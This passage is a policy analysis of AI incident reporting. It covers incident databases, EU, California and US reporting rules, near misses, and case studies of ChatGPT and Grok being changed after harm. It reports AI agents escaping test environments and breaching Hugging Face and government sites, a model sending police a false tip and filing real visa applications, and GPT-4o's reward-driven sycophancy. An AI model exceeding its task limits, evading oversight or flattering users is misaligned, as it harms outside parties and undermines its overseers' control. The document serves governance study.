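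Databases also differ in what they count. The AIID and the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, both include near misses. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose monitor scans news outlets, defines an incident as an event that led to harm and counts potential dangers separately as hazards. Nobody has settled how to count a fault that affects many people. The provider in the invented case found 40 conversations with the same bad advice, which could count as one incident or 40.

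News coverage also distorts the picture. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that these databases contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or widespread harms. The amount of coverage can also vary by subject. Abraham and colleagues found 565 reports about 75 self-driving car incidents in the AIID, or 7.5 reports per incident, compared with 4.4 for the database as a whole. The reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event, so the most recent months will tend to look safer than they were.

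### Why a rising count can mislead

The number of incidents a database records depends on three things: how much people use the systems (*E*), how often use leads to harm (*h*), and what share of the harm reaches the news (*r*). The expected count is *E* × *h* × *r*. The figures below are invented.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (*E*) | 100 million | 300 million | × 3 |
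| Harmful cases per million (*h*) | 1 | 0.8 | × 0.8 |
| Share reported in the news (*r*) | 5% | 10% | × 2 |
| Actual harmful cases | 100 | 240 | × 2.4 |
| Database entries | 5 | 24 | × 4.8 |

The number of entries in the database would increase almost fivefold even though each conversation had become 20% safer. Someone who saw only the entries could not tell whether this had happened or the model had become nearly five times as dangerous.

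Mengesha and colleagues try to separate these causes. They begin with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm and what period is covered. They then estimate harm and use separately for two periods and place the problem in one of four groups. A problem is "escalating", for example, if harm per use is rising and use is not falling. It is "mitigating" if use is rising and harm per use is not. If the evidence is so poor that the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, they do not classify the problem.

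The invented example would count as mitigating, even though the number of people harmed more than doubled. That label is useful for judging whether a provider's safeguards are improving, but a health service that has to treat the victims would care more about the total number harmed.

The method also needs accurate inputs. Suppose that each of the four estimates (harm and use, in each period) could be wrong by a factor of 3. If the errors are independent, their combined width on a logarithmic scale is √4, or 2, times the width of one error, so the estimated change in harm per use could be wrong by a factor of 3², or 9. A 20% improvement would be undetectable. Mengesha and colleagues compare trends rather than absolute numbers because biases that stay the same in both periods cancel out, but press interest in chatbots has not stayed the same.

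Their main example shows how hard this is. They asked how many conversations per year involved an AI system encouraging self-harm, or failing to discourage it, when a user in the US sought support. A language model searched the AIID and found two matching incidents in 2024, which it counted as two cases of harm. For 2025 it found 12, which it counted as between 10,014 and 110,025 cases.

This is not evidence of a 5,000-fold increase. Six of the 12 incidents in 2025 concerned individuals, and three were safety tests in which researchers had provoked the harmful answers. The other three each combined many cases, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about numbers of users. Almost all of the total must come from a few of these combined entries. Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a firm minimum for the true amount of harm, but this seems too generous when the entries include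 allegations and tests that put no user at risk.

Abraham and colleagues checked the AIID against a better source, California's records on self-driving cars. The state requires companies that test these cars on public roads to report collisions, and it also records how many miles the cars drive. They corrected the AIID's figures for reporting delays and distance driven, then used statistical models to sort each period into phases such as "rare" or "rapid expansion". They concluded that the models were inadequate by themselves and that a panel of experts should make the final decision about each phase with the models' help.

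There is no public measure of chatbot use comparable to miles driven for cars. Abraham and colleagues had to estimate the use of deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings of people) from the number of people who had bookmarked deepfake software on a website for programmers. They also describe how quickly a weak claim can gain authority. The AIID published an informal blog post calling deepfake fraud "a default business model", and four days later the Guardian ran a headline attributing a similar claim to a "study".

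News databases therefore work best as a list of things that can go wrong. A provider could use one to decide what to look for in its own traffic, where it can count both the faults and the conversations.

### What the laws require companies to report

Mandatory reports could be more complete than news stories because they do not depend on a journalist's interest, but the laws that require them cover few companies and few kinds of event.

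| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Public access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (models with systemic risk) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None required |
| EU Code of Practice (signatories) | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | None required |
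| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Serious incident | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National authorities | None required |
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority in urgent cases | Only an anonymised annual summary, from 2027 |
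| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Critical safety incident, as in California | 72 hours | The state's new oversight office | None required |
| US federal steps of October 2026 | Breaches, hacks, control incidents and near misses | "Immediately", according to a White House task force, but no deadline in law | Federal agencies; officials are still designing the process | Voluntary guidance includes sharing information publicly |

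The EU AI Act defines a *serious incident* as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The reporting deadlines for high-risk systems will in practice take effect at the same time as the act's other rules for those systems, which lawmakers have postponed.

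California's *critical safety incident* covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured;
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

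Only the last can apply before anyone is harmed. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect in 2027 with a 72-hour deadline.

Both the EU and California had such a duty in spring 2026, and California's had applied since 1 January. Mengesha and colleagues write that no other jurisdiction required AI-specific reports as of May 2026. This excludes China, although *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) listed China and the EU as the only two jurisdictions with a mandate in July 2025. The papers may disagree about whether China's rules are specific to AI.

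In the invented case, the patient's hospital visit could be a serious incident in the EU if the provider's model carried systemic risk and the harm to the patient's health was serious. The patient's choice to take the pills would probably not matter. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, the Commission considers an indirect link sufficient in its draft guidance on Article 73, as when a doctor acts on an AI system's incorrect analysis. In California the visit would not be reportable, because it fits none of the four kinds of event. Neither law would require a report about the first patient, whose pharmacist caught the mistake.

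Laws aimed at a few large developers also leave out models that people download and run themselves. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) respond to New York's law by calling for independent reporting of incidents involving open models and AI agents. They cite a demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that publicly available models, running locally, could power malicious software that adapts as it spreads between devices. Requiring providers to report incidents would rarely reveal an event like this.

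### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and compromised part of the systems of the model-sharing website Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. Five days later, OpenAI revealed that the agents were its own (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased OpenAI model.

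OpenAI also told the AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta cite the same article for the view that the act's definition arguably would not cover the breach, because it caused no death, injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights or serious damage to property.

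The wording of the act supports those who doubt that it requires such reports. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to report a serious breach. OpenAI had a strong practical reason to report because it had signed the Code, and the AI Office judges signatories by it. A company that had not signed could have made a reasonable case for not reporting. The dispute over whether the act covers events before a model's release adds to the uncertainty.

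By contrast, OpenAI filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the Commission confirmed this, and that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. The headline presents this as a failure to follow the rules, but the article accepts that the law does not make clear how severe an incident must be before a company has to report it.

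California officials said that the Hugging Face breach, the best-known AI incident of the year, did not meet the state's reporting threshold (GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, 2026). It fell short because the state's definition counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. Fischer and Presta find that none of the breakouts so far has clearly met the standard in the state laws. With a threshold this high, California will receive very few reports.

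### Occurrence, detection and notification

An Anthropic model sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected this in late September and notified the police in early October, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The police criticised what they described as a roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip.

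Almost all of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. After detecting it, the company took perhaps one or two weeks to notify the police. California's 15-day limit runs from the day a company discovers an incident, so Anthropic might well have met it if the law had covered the tip. Even New York's 72-hour limit would have saved only a few days. A shorter reporting deadline doesn't help a company notice a problem sooner, and could even give it a reason to look less carefully.

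A reporting deadline would have helped when one of OpenAI's agents breached an Australian government website. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month after discovering that the agent had entered a portal for Medicare statistics, then told the government by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its investigation.

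Each incident report should state when the event occurred, when the company detected it, and when it told the people affected and the authorities. Regulators could then see whether the company needs better monitoring or faster disclosure, which they cannot tell from the publication date alone. Automated monitoring is unlikely to be enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

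### Control incidents and cybersecurity incidents

Such events prompted the US government to act in October 2026. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. At its first formal meeting, it put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The next day, NIST, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). NIST sets technical standards, the NSA is an intelligence agency, and CISA protects critical infrastructure from cyberattacks.

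Johnson (2026) emphasises in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the guidance is voluntary. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires companies to report a breakout. The guidance lists ten practices, which run from preparation to recovery and end with telling affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. It mainly addresses organisations that train or test highly capable agents, although the agencies say it may also apply to organisations that deploy them.

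Its most useful contribution is to define a *control incident* as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the means of human oversight or the limits its operator has set on the task. An event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. A *cybersecurity incident* is one that targets information or a computer system. The agencies define the first by its source and the second by its target, so one event can be both.

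| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents compromise Hugging Face's systems | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's model sends the police a false tip | Probably | Probably not |
| A criminal steals hospital records without using an agent | No | Yes |
| Hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak a file | Not as the main cause | Yes |
| A chat app gives dangerous advice about blood thinners | No | No |

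When an agent obeys an attacker's hidden text, the agencies treat it as having received instructions, even though its operator did not give them. This separates it from an agent that strays from its task without instructions. A provider has to make the first better at recognising attacks and the second better at staying within its task.

The false tip fits the definition because the agencies list unauthorised communication with outsiders among their examples. Another episode, which Anthropic disclosed in October, also fits. Hoefer recounts that a model working on a practice copy of a US government form could not load the copy, found the real form online and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. The State Department processed none of them, and nobody had broken into its systems. A reporting scheme limited to cybersecurity could easily have missed both cases.

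The word "significant" is a weak point in the definition, because the agencies leave a shared severity scale for future work and ask each organisation to set its own criteria in the meantime. Two companies could classify the same event differently, much as two editors can with a database entry. The scheme also does not cover the last row of the table. A chatbot that gives harmful advice to thousands of people is not a control incident, but an agent that exceeds its permissions is, even if it does no damage.

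### The case for reporting near misses

The agencies define a *control near miss* as an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Their guidance gives companies channels for reporting such events to all three.

Near misses are useful mainly because they are more common than accidents. Suppose the provider in the invented case repairs its model and draws a second sample of the same size. A fall in hospital visits from one to none would prove almost nothing, but if dangerous answers fell from 40 to 20, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 1% of the time. The provider can therefore learn whether the repair worked without waiting for more patients to be hurt. Hoefer adds that a collection of near misses can show which controls fail repeatedly and which safeguards usually catch the problem.

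Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses and that AI has no widely adopted equivalent. GovAI recommends making near-miss reporting mandatory and extending it to training, testing and a company's internal use. Under the EU Code, a near miss can require a signatory to update its Model Report, but the signatory does not have to file an incident report.

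Volume would be a problem for a mandatory scheme. Johnson reports that many researchers at AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened in the summer of 2026. If each came with several near misses, a small government office could spend its time sorting reports instead of learning from them. Companies would also interpret "foreseeable" differently, so the most careful ones might appear to have the worst records.

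The best approach may be to require reports of serious events and keep near-miss reports voluntary but easy to submit. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries and considers both mandatory thresholds and voluntary channels. Voluntary reports cannot show how common near misses are, because nobody knows what share of them companies report. They can still show how safeguards fail, which is more urgent for a developer with a similar system to know.

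### Confidentiality, public learning and legal accountability

A candid report states what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff, regulator or prosecutor would want those same facts. A company that expects its report to be used in court has a reason to write a vague one, or to decide that the event was not serious enough to report.

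Governments have several ways to reduce this fear. The Commission's template for serious incidents makes clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. This protection is modest because a court could still consider the facts. GovAI proposes trials of *safe harbours*, which would shield companies from some legal consequences if they reported early and honestly. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) also supports safe harbours, and suggests that developers who join a voluntary scheme could pay a deposit and get it back in stages for taking part in good faith.

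How much protection companies need depends on how much liability they face. Fischer and Presta argue that companies are mostly not liable when an agent breaks into another organisation, because the main US law against hacking requires intentional access. If so, a safe harbour would do little to make companies more open about such break-ins. Companies have more to fear from cases involving users. Mengesha and colleagues mention lawsuits by families who blame chatbots for a relative's death, and those families have the strongest claim to know what the company knew. A reasonable compromise would protect the report itself but let courts obtain the underlying logs and messages as they would in any other case.

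Secrecy also prevents other developers from learning. GovAI notes that the public found out about the recent incidents from independent researchers, AI companies, the organisations that agents had breached and government evaluators. That list does not include mandatory reports to regulators. Mengesha and colleagues explain that reports in the EU go to different authorities, and that no rule requires anyone to combine or publish them. GovAI adds that the EU does not require an independent investigation or require developers to share what they learned with the rest of the industry.

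Removing names is the usual way to publish lessons without exposing the people who reported them. NASA's aviation reporting system does this with reports from pilots and other staff. Anonymity would work less well for AI, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models and many readers could guess which company a report described. California's anonymised summaries may have to be very general for the same reason. Publishing reports only after the company has fixed the fault, and without technical details that would help an attacker, would probably protect companies better than anonymity.

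Different readers also need different facts. The Philadelphia police needed to know at once that the tip was false, but did not need the model's full logs. Other developers need to know which safeguard failed. In *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly calls for timely notification of the right parties. On 28 October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international incident-reporting pilot so that lessons from serious incidents would spread beyond one country or company, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announces planned work on sharing incident information and on dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers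 and users.

Companies can publish accounts of incidents without waiting for these schemes. OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face breach and let METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigate it. Anthropic published its own analysis of its models' break-ins. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. As long as publication is voluntary, a company that stays silent can look safer than one that reports its failures.

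## Case studies of models changed after harm or new rules

Incident records contain little about what the company did afterward. Case studies can fill that gap if each one covers the same points: what triggered the change, who noticed the problem, how long the correction took, which part of the deployed system the company changed, which document it revised, and whether anyone measured the result. Two of the four cases below concern ChatGPT, and two concern Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI.

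### OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a since-retired model that was then the default in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, telling users what they seemed to want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

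OpenAI traces the fault to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring replies are made more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

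An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest reply leads by 0.2(1 − *w*) − 0.4*w*, or 0.2 − 0.6*w*, so it stays ahead as long as *w* is below one third. At *w* = 0.3 its lead is only 0.02, so a second small change that favours agreeable replies could put the flattering reply ahead, even if that change was harmless when engineers tested it separately.

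In OpenAI's checks before release, the model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an *A/B test*, which compares two versions on live users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Although OpenAI's Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, the company had not asked the testers to look for it and had no release test for it. OpenAI gave the users' response more weight than the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

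The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared because it also relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A model trained to earn such ratings tends to do well on a test that counts them. The test could show whether users liked the replies at the time, but not whether the replies were good for them. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin", but quoted the company's admission that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

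OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT-4o update on Friday 25 April and monitored early use over the weekend. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* quotes a 29 April post by Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that free users were back on the old version and paid users would follow. The first correction came about three days after the rollout began, and the full correction after about five.

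Users had little help in connecting the model's new manner to an update. OpenAI had expected the change to be subtle, so it did not announce it proactively, and its release notes contained too little detail. It promised to announce even subtle updates in future and to list their known limitations. It also promised to:

- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- give more weight to expert testers' impressions;
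- sometimes let volunteers try a model before general release;
- block a launch over problems with behaviour such as deception or personality, even if A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI's account contains no figures for how common sycophancy was before the update, during it or after the rollback. A rollback needs less testing than a new repair because the company already knows how the old version behaves, but the old version may also have flattered people. The GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, reported that sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o. Those figures describe a successor model, so they do not measure the rollback's effect.

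### Grok's altered prompts in 2025

Grok answers users in its own app and replies publicly to posts on the social network X, which Musk owns. Chauvin and colleagues mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok ran on X with altered system prompts. They attribute the incidents to rogue employees or bad updates.

In February, users found that Grok's prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and that the company removed it once users pointed it out.

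On 14 May, Grok began replying to unrelated posts with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. The next day, xAI said that someone had changed Grok's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, and that the change directed Grok to give a particular answer on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

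The third failure came less than two months later. Late on 7 July, an update to the code that feeds instructions to Grok restored some old instructions, including a line about not being afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Grok then praised Hitler in public replies. xAI disabled the bot's replies about 16 hours after the update, removed the old code, and apologised on 12 July.

These corrections were quick because xAI did not have to retrain the model and because Grok's replies on X are public, so thousands of people could see the fault and compare examples. If the pharmacy chain's assistant had a similar fault, each customer would see only their own conversation.

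Publishing the prompts lets outsiders compare versions and see when xAI adds or removes a line. They can see every change only if the published file contains every instruction the deployed system receives. According to xAI, the instructions behind the July failure came through a separate piece of code, so someone who checked only the published prompt could have missed them. A rule requiring review of employees' prompt edits might not have covered the change for the same reason. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the published prompt is the one in use. xAI's explanations did not include a count of the bad replies or a test of the repaired bot.

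### OpenAI's mental-health update

On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model, GPT-5, to respond better to people who show signs of psychosis, mania, suicidal thoughts or an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. The update followed growing public pressure and a lawsuit filed on 26 August by the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in April. They allege that ChatGPT had encouraged him for months, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*. Also in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its systems had sometimes failed in sensitive situations, and listed long conversations among the weaknesses it was working on.

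OpenAI was planning this work before the lawsuit, though the lawsuit may have sped it up. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that the original card, from early August, already described plans for better tests of how the model handles emotional distress.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports three measures of improvement for each problem. The first two compare the new model with the 15 August version of GPT-5, but for the third, clinicians compared it with the older GPT-4o.

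| Problem | Users with possible signs in a given week | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Failure rate on automated tests | Fall in undesired replies, as judged by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 0.07% | 65% | 73% before, 8% after | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 23% before, 9% after | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | About 80% | 50% before, 3% after | 42% |

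Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports these percentages alongside a user base of more than 800 million. With that many users, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some people appear in more than one group. False alarms could also inflate these counts. If OpenAI's detectors wrongly flagged 0.05% of users for psychosis or mania, 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. The estimates show that the problem is large enough to need attention, but they are weak evidence of how common these conditions are among users.

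#### What the clinicians did

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors wrote ideal answers, analysed and rated the model's replies, and advised on the approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to serious cases.

The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of their judgements, but some of that agreement would be expected by chance. A common measure that corrects for this is κ = (*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *a* is the observed agreement and *c* the agreement expected by chance. If half the replies were undesirable, *c* would be 50% and κ would be between 0.42 and 0.54, which is moderate. If only a fifth were undesirable, *c* would be 68% and κ would be between 0.09 and 0.28, which is poor. OpenAI describes the reliability as fair but does not give the figures needed to calculate κ. Some disagreement is natural, since professionals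 differ on how to answer a person in distress, but it means that no automated grader can match every clinician.

#### How much the model improved

The clinicians found a much smaller improvement than the automated tests did, even though they compared the new model with GPT-4o. OpenAI had reported in August that GPT-5 was already more than 25% better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the clinicians' result should reflect that earlier gain too. The clinicians may have been stricter than the automated graders, or their cases may have been harder.

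The automated tests also favoured the new model because their prompts, like OpenAI's other difficult prompts, came from cases that existing models had handled badly. Suppose two equally good models each fail 10% of prompts, independently of each other. On a test made only of prompts that the first model failed, the first would score 0% and the second 90%. OpenAI's selection was presumably less extreme, but the same effect could explain part of the rise from 27% to 92% in acceptable answers on mental health.

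The fall in undesired replies in real use matters most, and OpenAI is the only source for it. The company also made other changes around this time, including sending some sensitive conversations to safer models, adding reminders to take breaks and expanding access to crisis hotlines. OpenAI does not separate their effects from that of retraining. The addendum shows few side effects. On a test of factual questions, the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%, and the score on extremism fell by less than a point.

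City AM's *ChatGPT* argued that the upgrade offered "an illusion of care" and that vulnerable people remained at risk, with hundreds of millions using the product each week. The criticism is fair in that OpenAI measured the model's replies, not users' wellbeing. But all three measures improved for all three problems, which suggests that the replies changed in the intended direction.

OpenAI also revised its Model Spec to make several existing goals more explicit, including respecting users' relationships with other people and being cautious about affirming delusions. The company added mental health emergencies and emotional reliance to its standard tests for future models.

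### Later models and the promise to block launches

The next model, GPT-5.1, lost some of the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports lower scores for it than for the October version of GPT-5, and OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2 shows that scores recovered on only one of the two tests.

| Chat model | Acceptable answers, mental health | Acceptable answers, emotional reliance |
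|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 15 August 2025 | 25.1% | 68.8% |
| GPT-5, 3 October 2025 | 94.4% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 88.3% | 94.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 99.5% | 93.8% |

OpenAI described the decline in GPT-5.1 as slight, but the failure rate doubled for mental health and roughly quadrupled for emotional reliance. OpenAI's emotional reliance score for the August model also changed, from 50.7% in October to 68.8% just 16 days later. The measured improvement over the August model therefore shrank from 47 percentage points to 30, although neither model had changed. OpenAI had warned that the new tests might change.

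A similar decline occurred in August 2026, when OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's default model with new versions of GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 90.1% in simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 96.7% for the model it replaced. The decline was statistically significant, and the failure rate tripled. OpenAI released the model anyway because tests with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies, and said it would investigate why the two results differed.

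OpenAI had regretted a similar decision in April 2025, when it also trusted an encouraging A/B test over a warning from another source. Tests on live users are particularly weak at detecting rare problems, and OpenAI acknowledged for GPT-5.1 that their error bars were wide. Suppose each version in such a test handles a million messages, of which 0.05%, or 500, concern suicide or self-harm. If undesired replies to these messages rose from 2% to 3%, the count would rise from 10 to 15, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

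OpenAI had never said how large a decline would block a launch, so outsiders cannot tell whether it kept its promise. It could reasonably defend the release by pointing out that the simulated users were deliberately difficult, and that the new model still scored higher than the May version and made far fewer factual errors. OpenAI's next system card, for GPT-6 Astra, reports significant gains on a different set of self-harm conversations.

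### Measuring the effect of a revised specification

No company appears to have published a test in 2026 comparing models from before and after it revised its behaviour specification or usage policy. The nearest example comes from OpenAI, whose Model Spec of 18 December 2025 sets out how its models should treat users under 18. The August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 included tests of those standards for the first time.

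GPT-5.6 Sol scored 80.8% on eating disorders, up from 63.5% for the model it replaced, and 86.5% on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges, up from 72.5%. Its score on emotional reliance fell from 93.7% to 92.1%. OpenAI describes some of these results as gains but also reports no statistically significant differences, so even the larger changes are uncertain.

Every model in the comparison came out after the revision, so the scores cannot show the revision's effect. They show only that models can differ in how well they follow the same standards. OpenAI could provide the missing comparison by running the tests on GPT-5.1, which came out before the revision, in November 2025. It did something similar in October 2025, when it ran its new mental-health tests on the August version of GPT-5.

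### Grok's sexualised images of real people

In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok in large numbers to undress people in photographs. The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from 25 December to 1 January. Of the images it found, 53% showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Some images showed children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of these images at 23,000 or more, citing the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

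X at first put the responsibility on users. Cress and McMahon (2026) report in *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X* that the company answered the BBC by pointing to a statement from the start of January about people who prompt Grok to make illegal content. According to AP, X replied to other journalists only with "legacy media lies". The table lists each later demand alongside what the company changed.

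| Date | Demand | Change by X or xAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 January 2026 | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, asks X to explain itself by 9 January | Limits some image requests to paying subscribers |
| 12–14 January | Ofcom and California open investigations | Announces a block, for all users, on editing photos of real people into revealing clothing through the Grok account, and a block on generating such images where they are illegal |
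| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation | No announced change that can be tied to it |
| By 14 October | Ofcom raises concerns about children's access to pornography on X | Immediately tightens age checks |
| 2 December | The EU prohibition takes effect | No public account of any change |

The first restriction achieved very little. TechSpot found that it stopped free users from editing images only when they asked Grok in a public reply. They could still edit images on X's desktop site, in the separate Grok app, or by pressing on an image in the X app.

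The second restriction was broader, but its effect was uncertain. The Washington Times (2026) wrote the next day that, according to several reports, Grok was still undressing people in images. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported that a Commission official had told reporters X's measures had not convinced the Commission. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit images still on xAI's platform. That finding is limited evidence about whether the filter worked, because a company can block new images and leave old ones online.

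X announced the second restriction two days after Ofcom opened its case and on the same day California opened its own, which suggests that regulators caused the restriction. But several governments had also banned Grok or issued warnings by then, so the dates cannot show which demand mattered most.

X and xAI have not published figures on how many requests Grok refused before and after these changes. In February, an outside group could have repeated the AI Forensics count with the same method. Ofcom planned its own test that month, a "behavioural audit" using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert. It has not published any findings on Grok. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still open in October, when the regulator narrowed it to illegal content. The age-check problem that X fixed was not directly related to Grok.

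Vergnolle, a legal scholar, argues that X should have foreseen the harm. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year, but none of X's three reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". As with other forms of self-declaration, a company that decides which of its products to assess can leave out the riskiest one. The European Commission is now examining whether X assessed Grok properly (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

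### The EU prohibition of December 2026

The AI Omnibus, which postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, also banned systems that generate such images. The Commission proposed the package on 19 November 2025, before the Grok images spread, and lawmakers added the ban during negotiations. They reached a provisional deal in May 2026, and the law entered into force on 27 July, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock* (2026). The ban has applied since 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The rule became law about seven months after the first reports, and companies had another four months to comply.

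The EU ban on AI nudification covers realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows the person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. It also covers child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). Even if a provider didn't intend its system for this purpose, it can break the rule by putting the system on the market without reasonable safety measures (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). Examples of such measures include safe prompt design and abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026).

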